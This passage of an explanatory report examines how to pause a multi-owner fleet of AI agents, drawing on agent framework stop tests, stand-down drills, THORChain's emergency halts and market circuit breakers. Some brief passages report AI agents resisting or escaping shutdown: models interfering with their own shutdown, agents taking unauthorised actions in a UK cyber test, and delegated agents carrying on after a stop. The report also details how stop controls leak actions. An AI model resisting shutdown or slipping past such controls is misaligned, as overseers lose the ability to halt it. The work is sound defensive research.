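| The credential issuer | The renewal service | All three, wherever services check leases | Dealings with services that do not check |
| The model provider | The company that runs the model | Ohio and Texas | Commands already issued, and agents that switch to another model |
| The cloud host | The company that owns the computers | Ohio, and Texas if it rents its computers | Orders already sent to other companies |

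The agent's own software can stop it most cleanly, because it tracks what the agent is doing and can save its progress. But this method is unreliable, because the operator may not cooperate, the software may have bugs, and some models interfere with their own shutdown.

An agent's program may keep running after its model is stopped, though it has nothing to decide its next step. CIOL notes that a job stopped by Control Room can continue without model output. OpenAI still preferred to place the check on requests for model output. According to Raj, these pass through a few uniform systems, while its researchers' code is scattered and changes constantly. The same reasoning favours placing checks at gateways and credential issuers in a fleet with many owners, because there are far fewer of them than agents.

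Cutting off the computers that agents run on is the least selective way to stop them, but it can work when nothing else does. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a test of cyber abilities by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. After noticing unusual data transfers on July 28, 2026, the institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. It could do this because it controlled the machines. A cloud company that did the same to a customer might also take down a hospital's database running alongside the agent.

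Only the gateways and the credential issuer reach Singapore without the trader's help, so the charter has to rely mainly on them. The others are useful backups, particularly a model provider willing to act on the charter's orders.

### What carried on in "Stop Means Stop"

Many companies build their agents with a framework, which is ready-made software that goes around the model. Frameworks usually include functions for holding an action until a human approves it, cancelling a task, and setting a time limit. In July 2026 Khan published tests of these functions in six widely used open-source frameworks, and none of them reliably did what an operator would expect. The frameworks were LangGraph in its Python and JavaScript versions, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

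The most serious failure involved actions that an agent starts at the same time. Suppose an agent decides in one step to refund a customer, which needs approval, and to email the customer that the money is on its way. The framework holds the refund for a human but sends the email immediately, so the customer is told to expect the money even if the human then rejects the refund. Five of the six frameworks behaved like this. A faster human response would not have helped, because the other action finished before anyone could respond. The sixth framework, CrewAI, asks for human feedback only after an action has happened, so it had no advance approval to test.

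To find the limits of the problem, Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. The pause stopped all 694 later actions but none of the 577 scheduled in the same step as the approval, so it took effect one step late.

Cancelling a task was unreliable too. In every framework, at least one kind of action still took effect after the software had reported the task as cancelled. Both versions of LangGraph also repeated work when a paused task resumed, so an action taken just before the pause, such as a payment, could happen twice.

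Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks chosen to provoke the failure with simultaneous actions. The failure occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs. The rate was 44% with GPT-4o, 19% with Llama 3.3, 9% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and zero with DeepSeek. The rates differed only because some models requested the actions together more often than others. Whenever a model did so, the unapproved action went through.

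These rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday work. On a standard set of customer-service tasks, two of the models never combined an action that needed approval with a harmless lookup, although GPT-4o sometimes requested two consequential actions at once. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. But the flaw is in the frameworks, and a model that runs more actions at once to work faster would trigger it more often.

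The repair is a separate program called SoundGate. Before an agent can take any action that affects the outside world, it must submit the action to SoundGate, which holds it until someone decides whether to allow it. SoundGate blocks any action that a human has rejected, any action from a cancelled task, and any repeat of an action it has already released. With SoundGate in place, the failure occurred in none of the 1,200 runs. Each action took about a millisecond longer, and the agents completed the customer-service tasks without any action being wrongly blocked. Although SoundGate is small, Khan's more rigorous checks found two bugs that ordinary testing had missed.

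SoundGate works only if every action passes through it. Khan enforces this by having the operating system block the agent's tools from every network address except the gate's, so a tool that someone forgot to connect to the gate fails visibly instead of acting unsupervised. An operator can do this on its own computers, but the marketplace doesn't control the trader's computers in Singapore, so it has to put the gate in front of the services the trader wants to use.

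Khan tested pauses that hold a single task, but a global pause built on the same functions would have the same weakness. If 1% of a million agents were in the middle of such a step when the pause began, at least 10,000 actions would still go through.

### Payments half sent and machines in motion

Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can do more harm than letting it finish. The pause should therefore leave each agent in a safe state, meaning that the agent and whatever it controls can stay as they are for the whole pause without causing harm, and that someone can later continue or undo the work. Which states are safe depends on the action being interrupted.

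How an agent can safely pause during a payment depends on whether it can still take the payment back by itself. Suppose the purchasing agent is about to pay $18,000 for servers. If it has only drafted the payment, it can stop there. If the payment firm has confirmed the payment, the agent can save the receipt and stop. Stopping is dangerous when the agent has sent the request and is waiting for an answer, because nobody at the company will know whether the money has gone, and someone may send it again.

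The pause should let the agent's software wait for that answer and record it, but not send anything new. If no answer comes, the software should mark the payment as unresolved. Every payment should also carry a unique number so that the payment firm can recognise and refuse a second attempt. Even Khan's gate can't recall money already sent.

The agent also needs an accurate account of what happened. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a case in which a stop closed a request that was waiting for human approval, and the model was later told "denied, do not retry". After a global pause, a purchasing agent with this flaw would conclude that the manager had refused the servers, when in fact she had never answered.

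A machine in motion needs time to reach a safe state. A warehouse robot has to put down the server rack it is carrying, and a delivery drone has to land, because cutting its power would drop it on whatever is below. The charter could require operators to register a safe state for each such machine and the longest it could take to reach that state. The formula for the longest delay should include that time, which is why adding the robots raised the delay to 241 seconds.

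Some agents control a process that keeps running when the agent stops. In Ghoroghi's office building, the agent lets the cooling water run two degrees warmer between 2 p.m. and 4 p.m. If a pause stops the agent at 3 p.m. and nothing else can change the setting, the water stays two degrees warmer all evening. Pausing this agent safely means handing the equipment back to an ordinary thermostat.

In a worse scenario from Oren Perez's *The Law of Stop*, halting an agent shuts down desalination plants that are people's only source of water and take days to return to full capacity. No pause is safe in that case unless human staff or simpler software can run the plants. The charter could exempt such agents, but then nobody could stop the agents that could do the most damage. It would be better to admit these agents only after their operators have shown that the plants can run without them.

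A paused agent therefore needs permission for a few actions, such as putting down a load or cancelling an unpaid order. The list of permitted actions has to be short and fixed in advance, because otherwise an agent could keep working by describing any action as winding down. In an extreme emergency, the trigger holders may decide to skip the orderly stop, as the Covenant's Halt level does.

### What would show that the fleet had stopped?

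Official advice on stopping agents is still fairly general. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on August 20, 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will replace it. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on their agents immediately. They should also run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, and make it easy for others to see whose agents they are. DIGIT adds that an agent's instructions should specify when it must stop and ask for human approval.

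The advice is for organisations that run their own agents and doesn't describe a pause across many owners. The part about identification would still help with such a pause, because the marketplace needs to know whom to call if an agent is still buying chips at 2:05. Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx, commenting on the advice, said that someone has to be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting".

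An organisation can find out whether it has this ability by holding a stand-down drill. Homeland Security News Wire wants organisations to give agents no access to their systems until the agents have passed one, and to test them as a team. An agent that stops obediently may already have given part of its work to another. The commentator Gleb Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, describes a drill for an internet provider:

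1. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless, simulated changes. They include a message waiting to go to a supplier and an account update waiting in a queue.
2. Halfway through, the employee withdraws the agent's permission.
3. Someone checks independently that the waiting actions stopped, the agent's credentials no longer work, the tasks it had delegated were cancelled, and the logs recorded what happened.

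Tsipursky warns that a green light on a dashboard is not enough, and recommends using an outside evaluator.

Passing a stop test once is weak evidence that the stop works, because some failures depend on exact timing. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* reports a stop test that failed once in ten runs, and nobody could find the cause. It recommends testing the stop at every stage of an agent's work, such as while the agent is waiting for approval or in the middle of a command, and repeating the most timing-sensitive tests thirty times.

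After a real pause, the agents' own reports are the least reliable evidence. Eurasia Review imagines a military supply system whose main screen confirms a stop while a delegated agent keeps redirecting shipments through another service. The marketplace should look instead at the records of the systems that its agents depend on. If the pause worked:

- no gateway or payment firm accepted a new order or payment from an agent after 2:01:01, apart from the permitted wind-down actions
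- no order already under way was completed after 2:01:31
- every agent that was active at 2 p.m., and every helper it had started, is stopped or has an expired lease
- test agents that deliberately kept trying to buy were refused by every service

The test agents are there because an empty log might only mean that the logging had broken.

Inspecting a random sample of agents would not be enough to confirm that the fleet has stopped. If the marketplace checks 300 agents and finds none active, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the fleet is still running, but in a fleet of a million that could be almost 10,000 agents. The services' records are better because they cover every agent that used those services.

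They don't cover an agent that has gone elsewhere. OpenAI keeps checking its own infrastructure for models running outside Control Room, according to The Insider, but nobody can search the whole internet this way. At 2:02, the marketplace could truthfully announce only that the services under the charter have stopped doing business with agents.

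## How have collectively triggered pauses worked in practice?

No fleet of AI agents with many owners has paused itself, so most of the evidence comes from blockchain networks. A blockchain's shared record sits on many computers, called nodes, whose operators may never have met. The nodes run the same software, which on some networks includes rules for halting some or all activity. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) cites a scan of 166 networks in which 16 could already freeze funds and another 19 could have added that ability with fairly small changes.

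THORChain is an especially useful case because any one of its nodes can pause it, and many did during a theft in May 2026. It is an exchange where people swap coins from different blockchains, such as bitcoin for ether, without a company in the middle. At the time, its 93 active nodes held the exchange's coins in five vaults. A payment from a vault needed a signature that that vault's nodes produced together, each using a share of a key that none of them held in full. Every operator puts down a bond, a deposit in THORChain's own currency, RUNE. Nodes join and leave about every three days, in a process called churning.

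### One node, 72 minutes

Halting THORChain once took a public announcement from the lead developers and a third of the nodes switching off critical services, according to THORChain's *[ADD] THORNode Network Timeouts*. In several early attacks, people noticed the trouble quickly but had no fast way to react. The developers therefore gave every node a "big red button" with these rules:

- One node can pause the network for 720 blocks. A block is a batch of transactions that the nodes add to the record together.
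- Each further node that calls a pause adds 720 blocks, and each node that calls for trading to resume takes 720 off.
- A node can do only one of these things, once, in each membership cycle.

THORChain's own documents disagree about how long 720 blocks last. THORChain gave the figure as one hour when it announced the rule, while THORChain's *Emergency Procedures* gives about an hour and a half. The block time settles it. According to THORChain's *Under the Hood Constants and Mimirs*, a block usually takes around six seconds:

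720 × 6 seconds = 4,320 seconds = 72 minutes

During a pause, the nodes stop watching other blockchains, swapping coins and signing outgoing payments. But they keep adding blocks to THORChain's own record, so they can still vote on what to do next.

A longer halt requires three votes and lasts until the nodes lift it. Four votes can cancel it, five can reinstate it, and so on, so the side that gathers more votes wins a dispute. Changes to economic rules, such as the minimum bond, need approval from two-thirds of the nodes.

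The single-node pause is hard to abuse, because keeping the network paused for a whole three-day cycle would take 60 nodes, and more if anyone objected. The three-vote halt is easier to abuse, because it lasts until at least four other nodes notice and disagree. The original proposal assumed that abuse would be rare, since needless halts would drive users away and reduce the value of the operators' bonds. Buying votes is also expensive, as each node needs a bond worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

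### The theft of May 15, 2026

The first report by THORChain (2026) gives most of the timeline, with times in UTC:

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 1 | Someone with a new account on the developers' chat starts asking how to get a node admitted |
| May 13 | The node joins with a bond of about 635,000 RUNE, and the software assigns it at random to one of the five vaults |
| May 15, before 9:08 | The attacker sends about $10.7 million out of that vault |
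| Within about 52 minutes of the theft | Automatic checks halt trading and signing on six connected blockchains |
| 9:08 to 9:41 | A community member reports strange payments and calls for a global halt, and operators investigate |
| Soon afterwards | One node calls a pause, and 18 to 20 nodes eventually do the same |
| Over the same period | Nodes vote to halt trading, signing, the watching of other blockchains, and churning |
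| 11:01 | The developers make their first public statement |
| June 23 | Trading resumes, 39 days after the theft |

*THORChain resumes trading five weeks after $10.7 million exploit* (The Block, 2026) is the source for the restart date. The Block also reports that two outside observers, the investigator ZachXBT and the security firm PeckShield, flagged the theft before trading paused, whereas THORChain says the automatic halts came first.

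THORChain puts the full halt about two hours after the community's alarm in its summary, but about one hour after it in its timeline. The block numbers of the votes give more precise times for the last stage. The halts on trading and signing took effect one block apart, the halt on watching other blockchains followed 15 minutes later, and the halt on churning came 41 minutes after the first vote succeeded.

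Stacking 18 to 20 pauses of 72 minutes would halt the network for 21.6 to 24 hours. At 19:10, about nine and a half hours after the alarm, the developers said roughly 12 hours remained. That fits a 72-minute pause better than either pause length given in THORChain's documents.

### How a member emptied the vault

The theft depended on the attacker running a node in the network. THORChain (2026) explained the method in a second report. When the node joined, it submitted key material that looked valid but contained a hidden flaw. It deliberately failed one step of the joint signing process 864 times in two and a half days. Each failure leaked a fragment of another node's share of the vault key. Once the attacker had enough fragments, they could rebuild the whole key and sign payments alone.

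No single failure looked suspicious, because nodes often go offline or miss a deadline. The software charges a small penalty for this, which the attacker paid. The one clear sign was that a single new node accounted for far more than its share of the failures, but nobody was tracking failures by node. THORChain has since begun to add such monitoring.

As a member, the attacker also had a say in the response. If only one node has called a pause, a single resume order from any other node ends it. If an honest operator had spotted the theft and called a pause alone, the attacker could therefore have cancelled it. In practice, so many nodes called a pause that one resume order would have made little difference. Expelling the attacker's node was much harder than pausing the network because it needed 63 of the 93 votes.

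### What did each part of the response achieve?

For the automatic alarm, each node compares the balance a vault should have with its actual balance and reports any shortfall of more than 1%. If more than two-thirds of the nodes report a shortfall on the same blockchain, trading there stops.

By then the money was gone. THORChain had two other defences meant to act earlier, but both worked only on payments that went through the nodes. In one, a node refuses to sign a payment that would leave the vault short. In the other, large outgoing payments wait in a queue for up to an hour, which gives operators time to pause the network before the money leaves. The attacker held the full key, so their payments needed no other node's signature and presumably never entered the queue.

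The alarm stopped customers from trading against a vault with missing coins. It also alerted operators, who began to investigate when activity did not resume. But it seems not to have covered every affected blockchain. THORChain lists six blockchains as halted automatically, and Bitcoin is not among them, although Rekt's *THORChain* (2026), a critical account by an anonymous author, puts the loss on Bitcoin at about $3.3 million.

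The community's alarm and the manual pauses extended the stop to the whole network. The manual pauses required no prior agreement, so the first operator could act while the others were still reading the messages. The votes then replaced an expiring pause with indefinite halts. THORChain's developers said in announcements that they were content to let the manual pauses expire because the votes would keep trading and signing halted. Halting churning also kept the attacker's node from leaving and any accomplices from joining.

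The response did not recover the $10.7 million and probably did not protect the other four vaults. THORChain's first report credits it with limiting the damage to one vault. The second report's explanation is more convincing: each vault had its own key, so the attacker would have needed another node and another large bond to repeat the method elsewhere. The halts may have prevented a second attempt, but nobody knows whether the attacker planned one.

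The halt was also incomplete. A few days later the developers released a patch because the switch that was supposed to stop signing did not stop some of the software's internal signing. While they prepared the patch, they asked operators to shut down the signing component entirely. They then called for three more votes to close two kinds of trading that the earlier halts had left open. THORChain had written its halt rules years before and had used them repeatedly, yet these gaps remained, so anyone writing a new charter for AI agents should expect similar ones.

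### The halt that other members cancelled

Fifteen months earlier, the same rules had produced the opposite result. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, and began using THORChain to swap the stolen ether for other coins. On February 26 some nodes halted trading in ether. Other nodes reversed the halt within 30 minutes, according to DL News' *Thorchain watched Lazarus launder $900m in stolen crypto*. ForkLog quotes THORChain developer Oleg Petrov as saying that the halt needed three votes and cancelling it needed four.

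The operators who carried on earned about $5.5 million in fees from the hackers' transactions. John-Paul Thorbjornsen, one of THORChain's original developers, defended them by arguing that it is not an operator's job to judge who should use the network. He also argued that stopping the hackers would have meant halting every swap, and that customers would have gone to a competitor. A developer who had supported the halt left the project.

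Rekt contrasts this with May 2026, when the network halted over a loss of its own. The comparison is a little unfair, because a technical fault that lets someone drain the vaults is a much clearer emergency than customers with stolen money. But the operators' incentives also differed, since in 2026 every operator had a bond and a business to protect, while in 2025 the victims were outsiders and a halt would have cost the operators money. A pause that only members can call will probably work much better against threats to the members than against harm they do to others.

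### What Elem and Talmon found in 705 incidents

One network can show how a pause works but not how often pauses succeed. Elem and Talmon tried to measure the success rate using a collection of 705 thefts and failures from 2016 to 2026. They posted their paper in February 2026 and later corrected some of its figures.

They sort emergency powers on a grid. One side is scope, or how much an intervention stops. From broadest to narrowest, it can stop a whole network, one asset wherever people hold it, one application, one feature of an application, or particular accounts. The other side is authority, or who can trigger it:

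- A **signer set** is a fixed group of people who hold the keys, often the team that built the system.
- A **delegated body** is a council or committee with limited emergency powers.
- A **governance process** is a formal vote or some other broad agreement among the community.

THORChain doesn't fit neatly into any of these. Any single node can trigger a pause, a power that most networks reserve for a few people. A halt takes a community vote, but it needs only three votes, a threshold as low as a small committee's.

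Of the 705 incidents, Elem and Talmon exclude 104, such as the collapse of the FTX exchange, because no emergency power could have prevented the loss. That leaves 601 with total losses of $9.6 billion. Someone used an emergency power in 130 of them. For 52 cases, the paper's authors could verify the timing, scope, authority and outcome:

| Who triggered it | Cases | Typical time to contain | Average success |
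|---|---|---|---|
| Signer set | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Delegated body | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Governance process | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

"Success" here seems to mean the share of the threatened money that people saved, averaged over the cases. Slow votes don't work best, although the table can give that impression. All but one of the five governance cases mainly concerned what to do about money that someone had already taken or frozen, and some followed an earlier freeze by a smaller group. Elem and Talmon make this point too, and recommend councils as a compromise between speed and trust.

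The governance figure is also very sensitive to how cases are classified. An earlier version on the project's website, Legitimate Intervention Framework's *Mechanisms of Intervention*, gave it as 73.2%. The five remaining cases have success rates of 100%, 100%, 100%, 73% and 66%, which average 87.8%. Adding a sixth case with a success rate of 0% would lower the average to 73.2%, so removing one complete failure from the group would account for the entire increase. The paper reports reclassifying cases, and its reasons look sensible, but a figure that can change by almost 15 points when one case is relabelled is not much of a guide.

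### How the choice of cases affects the results

Elem and Talmon chose the 52 cases because good records existed, not at random, and checked those records against the official reports that teams published afterwards. A team that stopped a theft has good reason to write a detailed account, while a team that responded badly may publish little, which makes its case less likely to qualify. The success rates are therefore probably too high.

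The sample also includes only cases in which somebody acted. In 471 of the 601 eligible incidents, there was no emergency power or nobody used it in time. For a community deciding whether to rely on a pause, those incidents are failures too. *Legitimate Overrides*, Elem's summary of an earlier version of the data, reports that people tried to intervene in incidents accounting for 80.6% of the money at risk but recovered only 26.5% of it.

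Comparisons between the groups are also weak because the groups faced different emergencies. Signers tend to get the fast-moving thefts, where much of the money disappears before anyone can respond, so their lower success rate is not evidence that a council would have done better in the same cases. Classifying who acted also involves judgment. Elem and Talmon attribute a 2022 halt by BNB Chain's operators to a signer set, but a similar joint action on Sui to a delegated body.

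The response times have a different problem because they are measured from the first credible alert. Nobody noticed the 2022 theft of $625 million from the Ronin network for six days. On THORChain, the attacker had been collecting key fragments for two and a half days before the first alarm. A response time of 30 minutes excludes delays like these, so it is a poor measure of how quickly such attacks are stopped.

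### A few disasters account for most of the losses

Fewer than 50 of the 601 incidents caused about 80% of the losses. Elem and Talmon say the losses follow a power law, in which very large events are rare but much more common than a bell curve would predict. The statistical test they report, as usually interpreted, is evidence against an exact power law, but the losses are clearly concentrated either way.

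A simple success rate counts a $50,000 theft the same as a $500 million one, so a pause mechanism could have an excellent rate and still fail in the few emergencies that account for most of the harm. Drills and thresholds should be designed around those emergencies.

Elem and Talmon combine speed and risk in a formula. In words, it is:

expected cost = cost of the power existing + chance of an attack × (minutes to contain it × damage per minute + disruption from the pause)

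Suppose a marketplace for AI agents has a 2% chance each year of an attack that costs $1 million a minute. If signers take 30 minutes to pause the marketplace, the expected loss is $600,000 a year. It rises to $1.5 million if a council takes 75 minutes, and to $86.4 million if a vote takes three days. If pauses by the signers and the council are equally disruptive, the council is better only if members' distrust of the signers would cost the marketplace at least $900,000 a year more than their distrust of the council.

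Nobody knows how to measure distrust in dollars, and Elem and Talmon recommend treating that term as an aid to thinking. They tried to gauge attitudes by using software to score 271 online posts about interventions on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was 0.028, close to neutral. The formula also assigns disruption a single cost, however long the pause lasts. That is reasonable when comparing one hour with three, but a shop that can survive an hour's pause may not survive THORChain's 39 days.

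### Do narrow pauses work as well as broad ones?

In the 52 cases, interventions against particular accounts or features did no worse than those that stopped a whole application or network:

| | Accounts and features | Applications and networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 43.5% | 40.4% |
| Median success | 25.8% | 10.0% |
| Median time to contain | 90 minutes | 114 minutes |

The differences are small and do not prove that narrowing a pause makes it work better. People can freeze a thief's account only when they know which account it is, and those may be the easier cases. But the result is evidence against the assumption that stopping everything is safer. A narrow freeze that saves as much money is preferable because everyone else can carry on.

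A common weakness of narrow freezes is that they can miss a route. In November 2025 Sonic Labs froze a suspected thief's accounts within two hours, but 78.5% of the money still got away. The freeze blocked direct transfers from those accounts but not signed permissions, which let the thief move the money through an unfrozen account. Freezing an AI agent should therefore also cancel any permissions it has granted.

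In the same month, an attacker exploited a bug in Balancer, a trading application whose team could pause each of its pools only for a limited time after launch. The limit was supposed to reassure users that nobody could interfere forever. The team could still pause the newer pools, but it could not stop the attacker from draining older ones because its power to pause them had expired. Elem and Talmon suggest letting such a power end only after the software has passed specific security tests.

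### The Sui freeze and the vote that followed

The clearest case of independent operators acting together against particular accounts happened on the Sui blockchain in May 2025. A thief stole about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on Sui. Sui's validators, who operate its nodes, refused to process any transaction from two of the thief's addresses. This trapped $162 million while the rest of the network kept running.

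The freeze did not return the money, so Cetus asked for a community vote on a software upgrade that would recover it. Votes were weighted by stake, the amount of Sui's currency committed to each validator. The Sui Foundation abstained to stay neutral, and yes votes represented 90.9% of the stake. The money then moved to an account that needed four of six signatures, with the keys divided among Cetus, the foundation and the security firm OtterSec.

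The order of events was sensible. The validators acted first, when delay would have let the thief escape, and took only a reversible step. The decision to take money out of someone's account came later, with an explicit mandate. However, the community voted on the recovery and not on the original freeze, so the validators had already shown that they could block an account without asking anyone, which might worry someone whose account they froze by mistake.

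Sui's validators could freeze most of the stolen money because it was still on the blockchain they maintained. THORChain's stolen coins were on Bitcoin, Ethereum and other blockchains. The nodes on those blockchains took no part in THORChain's pause, and they accepted the thief's payments because the signatures were valid.

### Which features carry over to AI agents?

The marketplace for computer equipment could copy several of THORChain's rules almost unchanged. Each trigger holder could call one short pause alone, which others could extend or shorten. The first person to notice an emergency would not have to persuade anyone, and a mistaken pause would last about an hour. The marketplace would need to limit this power to a small group, because even rare false alarms would add up across many holders. It should also keep its voting system running during a pause, and delay large payments long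 enough for someone to stop them.

An attacker in the marketplace may also be a member. Even if the charter requires careful checks at admission, they may miss an agent that behaves normally for weeks before attacking. The marketplace should therefore look for patterns across many small events, such as one agent having far more failed payments than the rest. It also shouldn't let a single member cancel another's pause.

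Agent fleets lack two features of blockchains. The first is that a blockchain's nodes run identical software. According to THORChain, a node can produce valid blocks only if its software is fully compatible with what the large majority runs. When THORChain's developers found that some signing continued despite the halt switch, they could write one patch and ask every operator to install it. A fleet's agents use different models and frameworks, as the three agents in Ohio, Texas and Singapore do. Each kind of agent may fail to stop in a different way, and no single patch would fix them all.

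The second is that no transaction takes effect on a blockchain without its nodes. THORChain's *Ruminations on Decentralization* explains that a new block needs the agreement of at least 67% of them, so if enough nodes refuse, nothing happens. AI agents can't block one another's actions this way. An agent buying memory chips needs only a seller and a payment firm, so the purchase goes through even if every other agent in the fleet has stopped.

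The gateways and payment firms are therefore the closest equivalents to nodes, but they can refuse only the transactions that reach them. If the trader in Singapore moves to an outside market, the marketplace cannot stop the trades there, just as THORChain's operators had stopped their own network but could not stop a payment on Bitcoin.

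## How can a global pause fail or do harm?

A global pause can go wrong in four ways. The trigger holders may fail to call it, they may call it wrongly, it may miss the agents doing the harm, or it may do more damage than the emergency. Any of these could happen in the marketplace for computer equipment, even with 20 trigger holders, a sensible threshold of three and a working gateway.

### Why might nobody call it?

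By the earlier calculation, those 20 holders have a 99.98% chance of pausing the market within an hour of a real emergency if everyone who notices the emergency signs the order. If only half of those who notice sign, the chance falls to 91%. If only one in five signs, it falls to 32%.

Each holder may assume that somebody else is already dealing with the problem, as the agents did in *Aligning AI Teams*. Each also risks more blame by calling a pause than by doing nothing, because a needless pause is blamed on the three holders who called it, while all 20 share the blame for a pause that nobody called. And some holders may be profiting from the emergency, as THORChain's operators did when they kept swapping the Bybit hackers' ether.

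People may also delay a pause to avoid losing work. Logan Kelly, whose company Waxell sells software for managing agents, argues that operators hesitate to stop an agent if they would have to abandon three hours of unfinished work. Kelly's remedy is to save the agent's progress at every decision, so that someone can resume the task later. This is a vendor's opinion, but people plausibly stop agents earlier when they would lose less work.

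Toyota found another way to overcome reluctance. In *Killswitch Protocols*, Alston, Killian and David describe how workers at every stage of its assembly lines could stop the whole line if they saw a problem, although a stop was very expensive and restarting could take a long time. The workers used this power sparingly, and managers learned about faults from the people working closest to the faults. But Alston and colleagues think the system probably worked only because workers and managers trusted each other, which competing sellers have little reason to do.

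A duty rota would suit the marketplace better. One named holder would have to answer every serious alert within five minutes, either by signing a pause order or by recording why not. This would make the holder accountable for inaction, much as a safety lead made one agent responsible for problems that the others had ignored. A holder whose own agents were profiting from the trouble would have to hand over the duty. The holder would also need written criteria. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) complains that proposals for American kill switches leave it unclear who uses them, what they stop and when they are justified.

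Checking an alert takes time too. According to Alex Goryachev, OpenAI told Congress in September 2026 that its staff had 30 minutes to verify an alert, and that it was working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. If an attack costs $1 million a minute, losses reach $30 million during a 30-minute check. The marketplace could instead pause first and check during the pause, but only if mistaken pauses do little harm.

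### What if someone calls it wrongly?

False pauses add up even when each one does little harm. Suppose again that a real emergency happens once in 1,000 days. With a threshold of three, the marketplace also has about one false pause in that time, so about half of its pauses are genuine. With a threshold of one, it has about 182 false pauses for each real emergency.

After many false pauses, few people will take the next one seriously. The gateway will still refuse their orders, but trigger holders can ignore alerts, and operators can demand exemptions, vote for a higher threshold or move their agents to a market that never pauses. The security company Check Point warns that users may try to get around controls that interrupt work too readily, according to ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*. This is weak evidence because Check Point sells an alternative, but the warning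 is believable, since people disable oversensitive smoke alarms for the same reason.

The alternative is to compare each action an agent plans with its original task, block the dangerous ones and suggest a safe way to continue. In Check Point's own experiments, this prevented attacks about as well as plain blocking, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as with no protection. If it works as well in ordinary use, the marketplace would need fewer pauses.

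Other false pauses would be deliberate. Alston and colleagues argue that giving more people control of a kill switch also gives hostile people more ways to capture it, and that designers can manage this tradeoff but not remove it. They describe raiders who bought enough voting tokens to empty blockchain organisations' treasuries, and who spent less on the tokens than they took. A saboteur might also profit from the pause itself, as in the short sale of MakerDAO's tokens, or use it to switch off agents that protect a company's computers.

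Three corrupt trigger holders could also threaten to pause the market on its busiest day unless the sellers paid them. If a full day's pause would cost the sellers $1 million, they might pay almost that much to avoid it. If three holders could order only a 72-minute pause, as one node can on THORChain, the pause would cost the sellers about $50,000, and the holders could demand far less. A rule like Lido's, which removes a committee's power to pause after one use, would prevent the holders from carrying out the threat twice.

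An order can also stop far more than intended. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on that scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The marketplace would have the same problem with an order to pause only agents based in Singapore if its registry did not record where agents run.

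### Do people rush to act before a halt?

If operators expect a pause, they may hurry to trade before it begins and make the emergency worse. The best evidence on this comes from stock markets, many of which have circuit breakers that halt all trading after prices fall by a set amount.

China's circuit breaker took effect on January 4, 2016. It stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of the largest companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if the index fell by 7%. On the first day, the 15-minute halt began at 1:12 p.m. and the market closed at 1:33, according to Shine's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?*, so trading lasted only about six minutes between the two halts. On January 7, the first halt came at around 9:42 a.m., and DW reports that the index reached the 7% limit after one more minute of trading.

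The regulator suspended the circuit breaker from the next day. According to Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*, the regulator denied that the rule was the main cause of the slump but acknowledged a "magnet effect", in which investors sell as the index nears the limit and so push it there faster. Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) thought the two limits were too low and too close together.

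Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a mathematical model that explains how the magnet effect could work:

1. During a halt, investors can't sell their shares, whatever news arrives.
2. As a halt becomes more likely, fewer of them want to be holding shares when it starts.
3. Prices have to fall further to attract buyers, which brings the market closer to the halt and makes the remaining investors keener to sell.

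The researchers then examined trading in futures on the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that prices became more volatile as the market approached its limit, and that the increase was steepest close to it. This fits the model, but whatever drove the market towards its limit could also have made prices more volatile, so the pattern alone does not prove that the limit caused the volatility.

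Studies of China's stock market circuit breakers disagree. Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, analysed more than 30 million observations and found that share prices tended to fall further as the market neared its limits. This magnet effect was larger before the all-day halt than before the 15-minute one. But *Do circuit breakers impede trading behavior?* found no magnet effect between the two limits. Researchers have very few independent cases, however many trades they analyse, because the halts occurred on only two days.

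The American evidence is more favourable. The US market halts for 15 minutes after a 7% fall, and did so four times in March 2020 as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders tended to hold back just before these halts, the opposite of a magnet effect. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility rose immediately after trading resumed, but that the halts helped to stabilise markets overall.

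The first two of these sources represent exchanges, which run the circuit breakers and have a reason to think well of them. March 2020 was also a poor test of the magnet effect. Three of the four halts began within six minutes of the market's opening, one of them after one second, so share traders had little time to rush to sell. Hui Chen, the lead author of the 2024 study, told Vereckey that he saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning before the halts, and that it would probably have been fine without them.

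A rush seems most likely when everyone can see the trigger approaching, an ordinary bad day could reach it, and the halt will be long. If the marketplace adopts an automatic alarm at 10,000 orders an hour, every agent that needs servers will have a reason to buy immediately once orders reach 9,500, and together they will set off the alarm. Chen advises regulators to look for direct evidence of disorder instead of relying on prices alone. For the marketplace, that might mean a jump in failed payments or in orders that buyers later disown.

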